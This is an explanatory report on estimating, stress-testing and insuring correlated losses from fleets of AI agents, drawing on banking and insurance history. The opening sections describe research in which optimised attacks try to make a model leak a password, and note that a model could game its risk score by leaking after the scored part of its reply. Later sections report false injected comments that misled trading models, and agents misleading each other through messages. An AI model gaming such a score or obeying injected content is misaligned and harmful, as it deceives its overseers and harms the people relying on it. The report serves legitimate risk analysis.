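On realistic requests, the straight-line forecast can be too low much more often than Jones and colleagues found. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that the method tends to forecast slightly too high when the test and deployment sets contain the same kinds of request, and far too low when a rare, dangerous kind is missing from the test set. Jones and colleagues generated both sets with the same prompt, which may explain why their errors were mostly overestimates.

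No forecasting method can predict the effect of requests that have nothing in common with those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model to make its risks easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. They blocked training signals that would raise a request's risk, so that the model would not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

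One experiment used a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the requests were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 requests usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. One kind of training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 (nearly 8 for the error itself), while directly training the model to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated leaks.

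The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to improve performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method was clearly ahead only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 and 26. On the toxic user prompts, a gentler version of the new method's training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

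The method requires someone to score deployment-sized sets of requests during training, so it saves effort only if the model will need many later forecasts from small tests. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the training ruined the model's replies. In a run without the block on riskier changes, the forecast improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password after the part of its reply that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

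### One severe failure and many mild ones

One decision class can have a worse single case than another but a smaller total loss. The table compares a million refunds a month with 1,000 decisions that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a 5-million-dollar loss. The refunds appear twice, first with independent errors and then with a latent correlation of 0.2.

| | Refunds, independent errors | Refunds, correlated errors | Rare severe failure |
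|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of error per decision | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Loss from one error | $20 | $20 | $5 million |
| Chance of at least one error | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 99% value at risk | $0.2 million | $1.5 million | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $0.2 million | $2.1 million | $5 million |

For the severe failure, the chance of at least one error is nearly all the retailer needs to know, because a single error would be a disaster and two in a month are very unlikely. The chance of at least one refund error is not a useful measure, because it is close to 100% whether the bad months cost $0.2 million or $2 million.

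Jones and colleagues use the term *aggregate risk* for the chance that at least one of n answers shows the unwanted behaviour. Despite its name, this measure counts one bad answer the same as 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of requests to get the expected number of incidents, which is closer to a total. Its results depend heavily on what counts as a failure, so it reports them under three definitions. Multiplying the expected number of incidents by the average loss per incident would give an expected loss, but not a tail loss.

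Rare-failure tests can therefore estimate the error rate p in the single-factor model when failures are too rare to count, and the frequency of a severe event when a single occurrence matters. The business has to provide the loss per error. The tests can't estimate the latent correlation because they hold each model fixed, as the benchmark experiments did.

Estimates that need fewer answers could still make the correlation easier to measure. A vendor could estimate the rate of the same rare failure in 20 successive versions of a model and compare the spread in those rates with the spread expected from chance, as with the clerk's weekly checks. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries, importance sampling might take 500 answers per version, while most ordinary samples of that size would contain no failures.

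## Simulated fleets and stress scenarios

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the correlation instead of measuring it, then calculates how much a whole fleet would lose. Nagaraj and Lee did this for customer-service agents that can move money. They simulated 500,000 sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm.

Attacks cause most of the harm in this simulation. Each session has a hidden score like the one in the theory section, with a latent correlation of 0.55. An attack reaches the 3% of sessions with the lowest scores. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the loss falls from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius becomes 2.5 times as large. Some harmful actions are irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000, and an attack raises their probability from 0.5% to 10%. Sessions under attack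 made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

### What a shared base model adds to the buffer

Nagaraj and Lee calculated the buffer each agent would need against recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. The expected loss was $59 per agent.

| Fleet | Buffer per agent | Total for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent on its own | $2,245 | $575,000 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | $39,000 |
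| 256 agents on one base model | $782 | $200,000 |

An organisation that wrongly assumed the agents' losses were independent would hold only a fifth of the buffer it needed. But $782 is only about a third of the single-agent figure, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a fleet on one base model earns zero diversification credit. Zero credit would require all the agents' losses to rise and fall together exactly, and a latent correlation of 0.55 is well short of that.

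The formula from the theory section explains most of the difference. In the worst period in a hundred, it puts each agent's chance of being under attack at 41%, so more than half of the fleet is still working normally. If nearly all of the $59 expected loss comes from attacks, an attacked session costs a little under $2,000 on average. Multiplying that by 41% gives about $800, close to the simulated $782. Pooling agents on one base model reduces the buffer per agent, but only down to a floor.

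The floor depends on the correlation. The same arithmetic gives about $340 per agent with a latent correlation of 0.2 and about $1,300 with 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee chose 0.55 and all their other parameters for illustration. Their simulation is useful for checking the algebra and seeing which inputs matter, but $782 is not a reliable guide to a real reserve. The figure also leaves out the irreversible transfers, which cause the largest losses.

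### Limits that miss the danger

Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 per session and gradually strengthened review and recovery together. The 99% value at risk started at about $17,000 and soon fell below the limit, while the expected shortfall started at about $166,000 and levelled off above it.

In the simulation, review alone still lets an irreversible transfer through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. A manager who looked only at value at risk would have approved the system, but at $80,000 each, these transfers add 0.00066 × 80,000 ÷ 0.01, or about $5,300, to the 99% expected shortfall. To bring that amount below $2,500, the retailer would have to reduce their frequency to less than one session in 3,200 or remove the agent's ability to make them.

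Nagaraj and Lee also stress-tested a set of safeguards that met all their limits, worsening one input at a time. Raising the chance of harm per step by half breached almost every limit, and doubling the frequency of attacks breached two. Raising the latent correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 breached none, because each session still had a 3% chance of an attack and correlation affects only how many sessions are under attack at once. A limit on the loss per decision, however strict, therefore can't control the risk from correlation, and the organisation needs a separate limit on the fleet's total loss.

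Testing one input at a time can also make risk look lower than it is. When Nagaraj and Lee made all the inputs moderately worse at once, the results exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3.

In a separate simulation of 4,000 randomly linked agents, a large outbreak reached about 80% of the fleet when each failure caused two others on average. Dividing the fleet into 16 unconnected segments limited an outbreak to 5%, but the division has to cover every route between agents. In another run, each failure caused only 0.8 more on average through shared tools and credentials, so outbreaks died out. When agents could also mislead each other through messages, each failure caused another 0.4, and an outbreak reached 31% of the fleet. A retailer that gave each agent its own credentials but let them all read each other's notes could still have failures spread through the notes.

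### Language models in a simulated market

The agents in these simulations follow equations. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models as traders in a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and later fell to 90. In each of 100 rounds, the models saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Each market combined copies of one model with traders who placed random orders. The researchers varied the models' share of the market from 0% to 100% and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

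With accurate information, more models meant a smaller gap. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower one. In all-model markets, the gap was then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction with neutral comments, but between 42% and 68% did with the false ones, depending on the model. Whether agreement between the models helped or did harm depended on whether their information was right.

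The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from agreement. Any trader who believed the comments would have set too low a price, and no condition gave the false comments to only some of the models or varied them between models. Each market also contained only one model, so the results don't show whether a mixture would have done better.

The claim in the title, that better models can be riskier together, rests mainly on another test. Seven models each responded to 64 trading situations. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated between models. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, as Kim and colleagues found for more accurate models on benchmarks. Sharing a provider made no clear difference, whereas Kim and colleagues found that it increased agreement.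 The 21 pairs came from seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would. Weaker models may also answer more randomly, which would lower their measured correlation with every other model even if their underlying tendencies were the same.

Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results apply outside markets. One reason for doubt is that every order in a market moves a price that all the other traders then respond to. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, derives a loss that grows with the square of the number of correlated strategies when the market can't balance buying and selling without moving prices. Refunds have no common price, so doubling the number of agents with the same fault should only double the loss. But a false input shared by every agent is as possible in refunds as in trading.

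Medical billing may be closer to a market. Ross and colleagues describe, but have not tested, a case in which hospitals' agents seek higher payments and insurers' agents look for reasons to refuse them, with each side adapting to the other.

### Building a stress scenario

A retailer that can't estimate its latent correlation can still calculate the loss from a specified event. Srivastava requires such a calculation to list its assumptions but not to give a probability, and recommends leaving out tail measures altogether when there is no defensible distribution of losses. For each class of decisions that the event affects, the calculation is

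loss = decisions per day × days until the fault stops × stressed error rate × loss per error − money recovered

The table applies this to five events at the retailer. All the inputs are assumptions. Where an event affects two classes, the figure for refunds comes before the one for supplier payments.

| Scenario | Classes hit | Stressed error rate | Days until stopped | Recoverable share | Loss |
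|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | Refunds, supplier payments | 30%, 5% | 10 | 4%, 70% | $1.9 million |
| Shift in incoming cases | Refunds | 3% | 30 | 13% | $0.5 million |
| Corrupted supplier file | Refunds, supplier payments | 6%, 40% | 12, 21 | 17%, 70% | $0.8 million |
| Repeated attack | Refunds | 100% of 50,000 extra requests | 5 | 0% | $1.0 million |
| Loss of the provider | Refunds, supplier payments | No change, because staff take over | 7 | 0% | $0.7 million in staff costs |

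Suppose both agents read a file of each supplier's return terms and bank details, and a faulty import corrupts it by deleting some "final sale" labels and attaching some account numbers to the wrong suppliers. For 12 days, the refund agent wrongly pays 6% of 400,000 requests, which comes to 24,000 refunds worth $480,000. Staff can pursue 10,000 wrong refunds a month and recover two-fifths of those, so they get back $80,000 and the retailer loses $400,000.

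The wrong supplier payments go unnoticed for 21 days, until suppliers complain that they haven't been paid. By then the agent has made 70 payments, and 28 of them, worth $1.4 million, have gone to the wrong accounts. If banks return 70% of the money, the retailer loses $420,000, which brings the total loss from refunds and supplier payments to $820,000. Supplier payments cause slightly more than half of that total, although their monthly exposure is only a quarter that of refunds.

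Having a clerk approve each payment might not help, since a clerk who checks the account number against the same file will find that it matches. Srivastava's rule for such cases is to assume the worst unless there is evidence that the two checks fail independently. If a clerk misses 10% of wrong payments and an automatic check misses 20%, 2% will get past both if the failures are independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the stress scenario should use 10%, the largest share that could get past both.

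The retailer can use the scenario to see which assumptions matter. Each extra day before detection costs about $60,000. Recovering 80% of the misdirected payments instead of 70% would save $140,000, so arranging fast recalls with the bank could save more than finding the fault two days earlier.

In the refund scenarios, the share of the loss that staff can recover falls as the number of wrong refunds rises, because the number of staff stays the same. Staff recover 20% of the loss in an ordinary month, 17% with the corrupted file, and 4% with the faulty update, which produces 100,000 wrong refunds. Applying the 20% rate to the faulty update would overstate the money recovered by $320,000.

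The maximum loss from a repeated attack can't be estimated from the usual number of requests, because the attacker can submit more. The scenario needs an estimate of how many extra requests would get through before somebody intervened. When the provider fails, the error rate may not rise, but the retailer pays staff $3 for each of 233,000 refund requests until the service returns. It should check in advance whether it could find enough people.

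A shift in incoming cases, such as a new product line with unfamiliar return rules, is the mildest scenario in the table, but it could last the longest because managers may mistake the extra errors for normal seasonal variation. Even the ten days allowed for the faulty update may be too short, because the three faults in the operating records took from four weeks to nearly three years to stop after the first warning. The retailer could get a better estimate by adding a harmless, labelled fault to a test copy of the process and timing how long staff take to find and stop it.

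*Stochastic Optimization System for Bank Reverse Stress Testing* recommends using many severe scenarios, because passing a lenient test creates a false sense of security. It also recommends including second-round effects. In the supplier-file scenario, for example, unpaid suppliers might stop delivering, and customers whose orders never arrived would then ask for refunds.

The retailer might ask a language model to write the scenarios, but this can leave the same gaps every time. In *REGATTA* (2026), a study of tests for business agents, three models together wrote 180 sets of 30 scenarios. The study compared them with a checklist written independently of the models and found that all 5,400 scenarios missed the same 22 items, including some required consumer disclosures. Asking for more scenarios, or asking another model, would probably not have filled these gaps.

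### Starting from the loss

A reverse stress test reduces dependence on a list of scenarios. The Basel Committee lists it as a standard method, alongside changing one input at a time and working through whole scenarios. For the retailer, the intolerable outcome is again a loss of $5 million in a month.

The refund agent handles about $667,000 of requests a day, so losses from a fault reach $5 million when the error rate times the number of days equals 7.5. That takes 25 days at an error rate of 30% and 10 days at 75%. If the error rate stays below 25%, refunds alone can't cause a $5 million loss within a month. The retailer can therefore concentrate on detecting large faults within a week or so and leave smaller ones to its ordinary checks.

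If the agent can enter any amount when paying suppliers, a single wrong payment can lose $5 million. At the usual $50,000 each, all 100 payments in the month would have to go wrong, with nothing recovered, to lose that much. None of the five scenarios in the table includes the single large payment, because they all assume payments of the normal size. The analyst finds it by asking what the agent is able to do, regardless of its past behavior. If software outside the model rejects any payment above $100,000, the same loss takes at least 50 wrong payments.

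A reverse stress test should lead to decisions like this one. Under the European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines, which the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Reverse stress test* reproduces in part, banks should decide what action they would take and when, and align the risk they are willing to accept with the risk the test reveals.

Banks can automate part of the search. Albanese, Crépey and Iabichino (2020), in *Reverse Stress Testing*, simulate a bank's portfolio and pick out the scenarios that contribute most to its cost of capital. A retailer could simulate 100,000 months, keep those with losses above $5 million, and see what they have in common. But the simulation will combine only the faults that somebody has put into it. If every simulated payment is $50,000, the single payment of $5 million will never appear, so the retailer still needs to go through each agent's permissions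 by hand.

Nagaraj and Lee run a simple reverse test on their own safety limit by applying it to a year's volume of work. The limit allows an irreversible transfer in one session out of 1,000, and review brings the rate down to 0.66 in 1,000. At a million sessions a year, that rate would produce about 660 irreversible transfers, costing about $53 million at $80,000 each. They conclude that the organisation should make such transfers impossible for the agent, because no tolerable failure rate per session would be low enough at that volume.

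### Coding agents and clinical triage

Nagaraj and Lee also apply their framework to fleets whose main losses are not financial, though they give no figures for these examples. They keep a separate limit for each kind of harm because no rate for converting between, say, lost data and an outage would be defensible.

Their first example is a fleet of coding agents that share a base model and the tools for releasing software. The agents can cause outages, lose data or introduce security flaws. A bad model update or a malicious software package could affect all of them at once, and shared passwords could let a failure spread from one agent to another. Releasing an update to a few agents first limits the damage from a bad one, and separate passwords limit how far a failure can spread. If 10 of 200 agents receive an update a week early and a fault shows up within that week, it affects 5% of the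 fleet.

A reverse stress test for this fleet could start with the permanent loss of a customer database. The analyst would list the agents that can delete the database and check whether any of them can also delete its backups. If one can, the remedy is to remove one of the two permissions. This test doesn't require an estimate of an error rate or a correlation.

The second example is a fleet of assistants that help decide how urgently patients need care. The assistants hardly affect one another, so Nagaraj and Lee expect the main danger to be a change that affects all of them together, such as a model update or an illness with unfamiliar symptoms. If a fleet assesses 10,000 patients a week, 500 of them seriously ill, and the assistants miss 2% of the serious cases but clinicians catch four-fifths of those misses, 2 seriously ill patients a week go unrecognised. If an outbreak then doubles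 the number of serious cases, the assistants miss 10% of them because the symptoms are unfamiliar, and overworked clinicians catch only two-fifths of the misses, the number of unrecognised patients rises to 60 a week. The three changes would multiply the harm by 2, 5 and 3 if they happened separately, and they multiply it by 30 when they happen together.

Checking records afterwards would not help patients who had already gone without treatment. Nagaraj and Lee propose that a clinician approve every high-risk decision before it takes effect, which they classify as prevention rather than review. A hospital adopting this proposal would still have to test whether its clinicians could keep up with the approvals during an outbreak.

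## The record of these measures in banking and insurance

Banks and insurers have used these measures for decades, and their experience shows how the calculations fail. The best-known failure involved the same hidden-score model that would turn the retailer's error rate into a tail loss.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. The junior tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only after the layers below it were used up. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a claim loses money only if both default. The claim has a 1% chance of loss if the defaults are independent and a 10% chance if the bonds always default together. The estimated risk of a senior tranche therefore depends heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults.

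*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) simulates 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that did. The junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of a pool's losses, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. The paper then pools the 40 middle tranches and divides that pool into tranches in the same way, as banks had done with mortgage securities. It then changes one input at a time and rates the tranches again. The table omits the plus and minus signs from the ratings.

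| Tranche | Original rating | Correlation setting 0.2 → 0.4 | Correlation setting 0.2 → 0.6 | Default probability 5% → 7.5% | Default probability 5% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first slicing | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle, first slicing | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior, second slicing | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, second slicing | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

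Raising the default probability to 7.5% would barely affect the bonds' own ratings, which would stay in the BB range. At 10%, the middle tranche of the second slicing loses half its expected payoff. The senior tranche of the first slicing loses only 0.01% of its expected payoff, but drops to A because an AAA rating allows almost no chance of default.

The correlation setting is probably the weight on the common factor, √ρ, rather than the latent correlation, ρ. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the single-factor model gives the middle tranche of the first slicing about a 9% chance of a loss, but Coval and colleagues report 2.07%. A latent correlation of 0.04, the square of 0.2, reproduces their figure. Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore raise the latent correlation from 0.04 to 0.36. So the ratings held up under fairly large errors in correlation better than the labels suggest,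 but they were sensitive to quite small errors in the default rate.

The retailer's reserve has the same weakness. With an average error rate of 1% and a latent correlation of 0.2, a reserve of $2.9 million falls short in one month out of a thousand. It falls short in about one month out of 150 if the true average error rate is 2%, and in about one month out of 60 if the error rate is right but the latent correlation is 0.6.

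Coval and colleagues recommend treating such inputs as uncertain instead of choosing one value. If the retailer considers latent correlations of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely, it needs a reserve of about $7.5 million to fall short in only one month out of a thousand. Nearly all of the extra reserve is needed because the correlation might be 0.6.

### What the Gaussian copula did and did not cause

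The rating models of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all used versions of the Gaussian copula, which links defaults through normally distributed hidden scores. Many people blamed this formula for the crisis, and part of the criticism is fair. The formula can reduce the dependence between thousands of mortgages to one number, which made it easy to rate complicated securities quickly. It also implies that extreme events become nearly independent further into the tail, whereas a national fall in house prices causes many mortgages to default together.

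But the simulation by Coval and colleagues is a good reason not to put most of the blame on the formula. They generated the defaults with the Gaussian copula, so the formula was exactly right in their simulated world, but the ratings still collapsed because the inputs were wrong.

The inputs actually used came from years when house prices were rising. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Fitch answered that its models would "break down completely". The models assumed that prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. Subprime lending also had little history on a large scale. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the borrowers' credit quality fell. Many mortgage pools contained loans from the same areas and years, which made defaults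 more correlated.

Rating agencies and banks had financial incentives not to look for these problems. Issuers paid for the ratings, and Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured products. Bank capital rules required half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in pools of asset-backed securities. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime securities traded at about 5 cents on the dollar.

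An organisation repeats Fitch's mistake if it estimates a correlation from a year of data that includes no bad model update. It can at least ask the investment firm's question about its own calculation, by running a reverse stress test to find what would exhaust its reserve.

### The shared cause that nobody had measured

Companies tend to fail in clusters, and known causes such as recessions and falling share prices explain part of this. Credit modelers commonly assumed that these causes explained all of the clustering, so that defaults would be independent once the causes were taken into account. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested this assumption on US corporations from 1979 to 2004.

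Their test starts with a model that gives every company a monthly default probability based on the company's condition and the state of the economy. The analyst adds up the probabilities and divides the record into stretches with the same number of expected defaults, for example eight. A stretch might last a few months in a recession and two years in a boom. If known causes explain all the clustering, dividing the record this way removes it, and the number of actual defaults per stretch follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

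The data did not fit this pattern, and some evidence suggested that defaults clustered more than the known causes would produce. One company's failure might have brought down others, or the companies might have shared a cause that the model left out. The default probabilities might also have been wrong, since the test rejects only the joint assumption that the probabilities were correct and the defaults independent.

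In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) then added an unobserved common factor to the model. They found strong evidence for this factor even after controlling for the observable causes that best predicted individual defaults. Leaving it out made estimates of extreme losses on their test portfolios about ten times too low.

The retailer can run the same test on its own refunds. Suppose the clerk checks 1,000 refunds a week and predicts the number of errors from the logged model version, prompt template and data source. The clerk divides the record into stretches with 10 expected errors each, so a stretch lasts a week with an ordinary version and half a week with a version that is wrong twice as often. If these three conditions explain all the changes in the error rate, only about one stretch in 290 should contain 20 errors or more. If 6 in 100 do, something the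 retailer has not logged is changing the error rate.

When some Claude requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025, the problem could have looked like this to a customer, because the model's name stayed the same. Vendors rarely tell their customers about such changes, so an analyst who counts only the correlation explained by logged conditions will underestimate the tail. The retailer should include variation between weeks in its calculation even if it never finds the cause. The factor of ten applies to corporate debt and doesn't show how large the correction for refunds should be.

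### Why regulators gave up on banks' own models of operational loss

If a bank's AI agent pays a refund by mistake, the bank has an operational loss, meaning a loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. These losses resemble AI errors more closely than loan defaults do. A bank knows which borrowers have stopped paying, but it may not discover a faulty process for years. Most operational losses are small, but a few are enormous.

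Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk. The capital had to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and a bank could base its model on as little as five years of data on its own losses, supplemented by other banks' losses and experts' scenarios.

An example shows why the data could not support this. Suppose a bank has 20 losses above $1 million in an average year, and the share of them above x million dollars is x^(−α). The bank should then have a single loss above about 20,000^(1/α) million dollars in only one year out of a thousand. Five years of records contain about 100 losses, from which the bank estimates α as 1.5, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate puts the one-in-a-thousand-year loss at about $740 million. But the records are compatible with values of α from 1.2 to 1.8, which give losses from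 $3.8 billion down to $250 million. Two careful banks with the same risk could easily report very different capital needs, and both would prefer the lower figure.

The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing these models in 2016 and replaced them in its final rules of December 2017. It objected to their complexity and to the lack of comparability between banks. The new formula is

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

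The business indicator component is 12% to 18% of a measure of the bank's size calculated from its income and expenses. The multiplier depends on how this component compares with 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. If the two are equal, the multiplier is 1, and if the losses then double, it rises only to 1.24. National supervisors can fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK did, so that past losses don't affect the requirement.

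The formula is crude, and a bank gets little or no credit for improving its controls. A retailer that copied it would reserve a fixed percentage of the value it delegates, with a small adjustment for past losses. This would be a reasonable starting point for a firm with one year of records, but the firm would need another way to reward a team that can stop a faulty agent within an hour instead of ten days.

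### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Trading losses are much easier to measure, because banks can calculate them every day. But banks typically estimated value at risk from recent price movements, so several calm years before 2008 made their portfolios look safe. In 2009, the Basel Committee required an additional calculation based on a period of severe stress. In 2016, it adopted rules that replace the 99% value at risk with a 97.5% expected shortfall calibrated to a stressed period.

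If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% value at risk and the 97.5% expected shortfall are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ more when the tail is heavier, and in the example of a thousand months of refunds they are $1 million and $1.82 million. A bank whose worst losses are far beyond the old cutoff therefore has to hold more capital under the new measure, expected shortfall.

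The Committee also limited the benefit that banks could claim from diversification. A bank calculates expected shortfall for all its modelled positions together, and then separately for each type of risk, such as interest rates or share prices. The charge uses the average of the joint figure and the sum of the separate ones. If the retailer's refunds and supplier payments had separate expected shortfalls of $3.5 million and $1 million and a joint figure of $3.8 million, this rule would give $4.15 million. The retailer would get half the benefit that its correlation estimate implies, which is a sensible precaution when the estimate comes from a short record.

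Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. A bank's losses should exceed its 99% daily value at risk on two or three days in a trading year, and a supervisor can count those days. Checking expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses, requires many such losses. The Committee therefore still uses value at risk to test banks' trading models, and it kept a 99.9% value at risk for loans. The retailer could likewise count the days on which refund losses exceed a forecast, but this would test only its model of ordinary variation and reveal very little about a fault that had never happened.

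### One model failure, many insurance claims

Insurance depends on most policyholders not having a loss in the same month. Suppose 1,000 retailers buy cover for a fault that costs $6 million and has a 0.5% chance of occurring each month. The insurer expects to pay $30 million a month on average. If the faults are independent, it will have 13 claims or fewer, costing up to $78 million, in 99.9% of months. If all the retailers use one model and the fault affects them all together, the insurer pays nothing in most months and $6 billion in a month when the fault occurs.

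Selling more policies doesn't remove this risk, just as adding more agents to a fleet doesn't remove the risk from a fault they all share. The variance formula in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a standard deviation of about $423,000 per policy for the average loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines whether the failure of a shared model meets six traditional conditions for insurability. The timing is random, customers can't cause the failure themselves, and the vendors' incident histories give some idea of its probability. But losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover it.

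The paper assumes that a failure affects every user of the model at once, which is too pessimistic. Real failures can be partial, like the misrouting bug in Anthropic's service. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) add in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps if the first model stops working, but probably not if the first model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices. They also report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so even a partial failure could produce thousands of claims.

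When one fault causes many losses at a company, the wording of its insurance policy determines whether they count as one event or many. Suppose a faulty update causes a retailer to issue 100,000 wrong refunds of $20 each, and the retailer must bear the first $100,000 of losses from each event. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate event, but $1.9 million if the whole update counts as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what makes several losses count as one.

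### Exclusions and limits

In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI. Kalinich, the Aon specialist, said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims caused by one provider's error.

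Exclusions became easier to adopt in 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional ones for generative AI. Verisk is considering more for AI agents, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it would advise its clients to seek cover elsewhere.

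Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing wording instead. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, adds that some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for losses that a single model causes at many organisations. Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover the retailer's faulty update, because most of these policies require a security event and an agent that wrongly pays refunds is using access the retailer gave it. The law firm Fenwick recommends that companies check how their policies would treat possible AI claims, and consider options such as a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers.

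Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the billions in cover that the largest AI companies want are not available anywhere. A $50 million limit would cover the retailer's $6 million month. But Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, and some insurers already exclude large-scale outages at those providers. If the retailer's insurer follows this advice, the policy will cover scattered mistakes, which the retailer could afford anyway, but not the shared fault that could cause its largest loss.

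*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the most detailed account of this market. Its best-known finding is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The Wall Street Journal attributes the same figure to Aon, which employs three of the report's co-authors, so both sources are probably using the same estimate. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC also sells certification and insurance for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The low limits and the filed exclusions are better evidence of the problem,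 because insurers give up business when they refuse to cover a risk.

The AIUC report also estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses grew. If so, the average loss per decision could fall while the tail gets heavier. The evidence for both trends is weak. Trout and colleagues call their incident data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the larger losses come from a handful of lawsuits. In one of these, a solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary.

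### Pricing a risk without claims

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes an explicit premium:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × 95% expected shortfall

Here θ is an ordinary margin for costs and profit, and λ is the charge for tail loss. In the thousand months of refunds, the retailer's expected loss is $143,000 a month and its 95% expected shortfall is $960,000. If θ is 0.2 and λ is 0.3, the premium is about $460,000 a month. If λ is 1 instead, the premium is $1.13 million, nearly eight times the expected loss, and the retailer would do better to keep its own reserve.

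The paper's simulations show the same conflict. With λ at 1, adding a charge for tail risk to premiums raised the rate at which they covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%. But at that price, insurance was worthwhile for only about half of the simulated deployments. That share rose to 67.5% when the agent stopped or asked for review before risky actions.

The method estimates a task's loss from its *trace*, the record of what the agent did, and from the customer's exposed assets. In a synthetic portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the "true" losses came from a formula that uses the same trace and customer information, which makes the result less impressive. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the trace score distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is useful but weak. No record of insurance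 claims exists yet to check the prices against, and the paper presents its results as a way to compare policies rather than as actual rates.

Trout and colleagues would use performance tests to help make up for the missing claims data. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers the usual benchmarks, which measure accuracy on fixed sets of data, poorly suited to underwriting, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. An insurer also needs to know how many customers' agents would fail together, which a test of one customer's agent can't measure.

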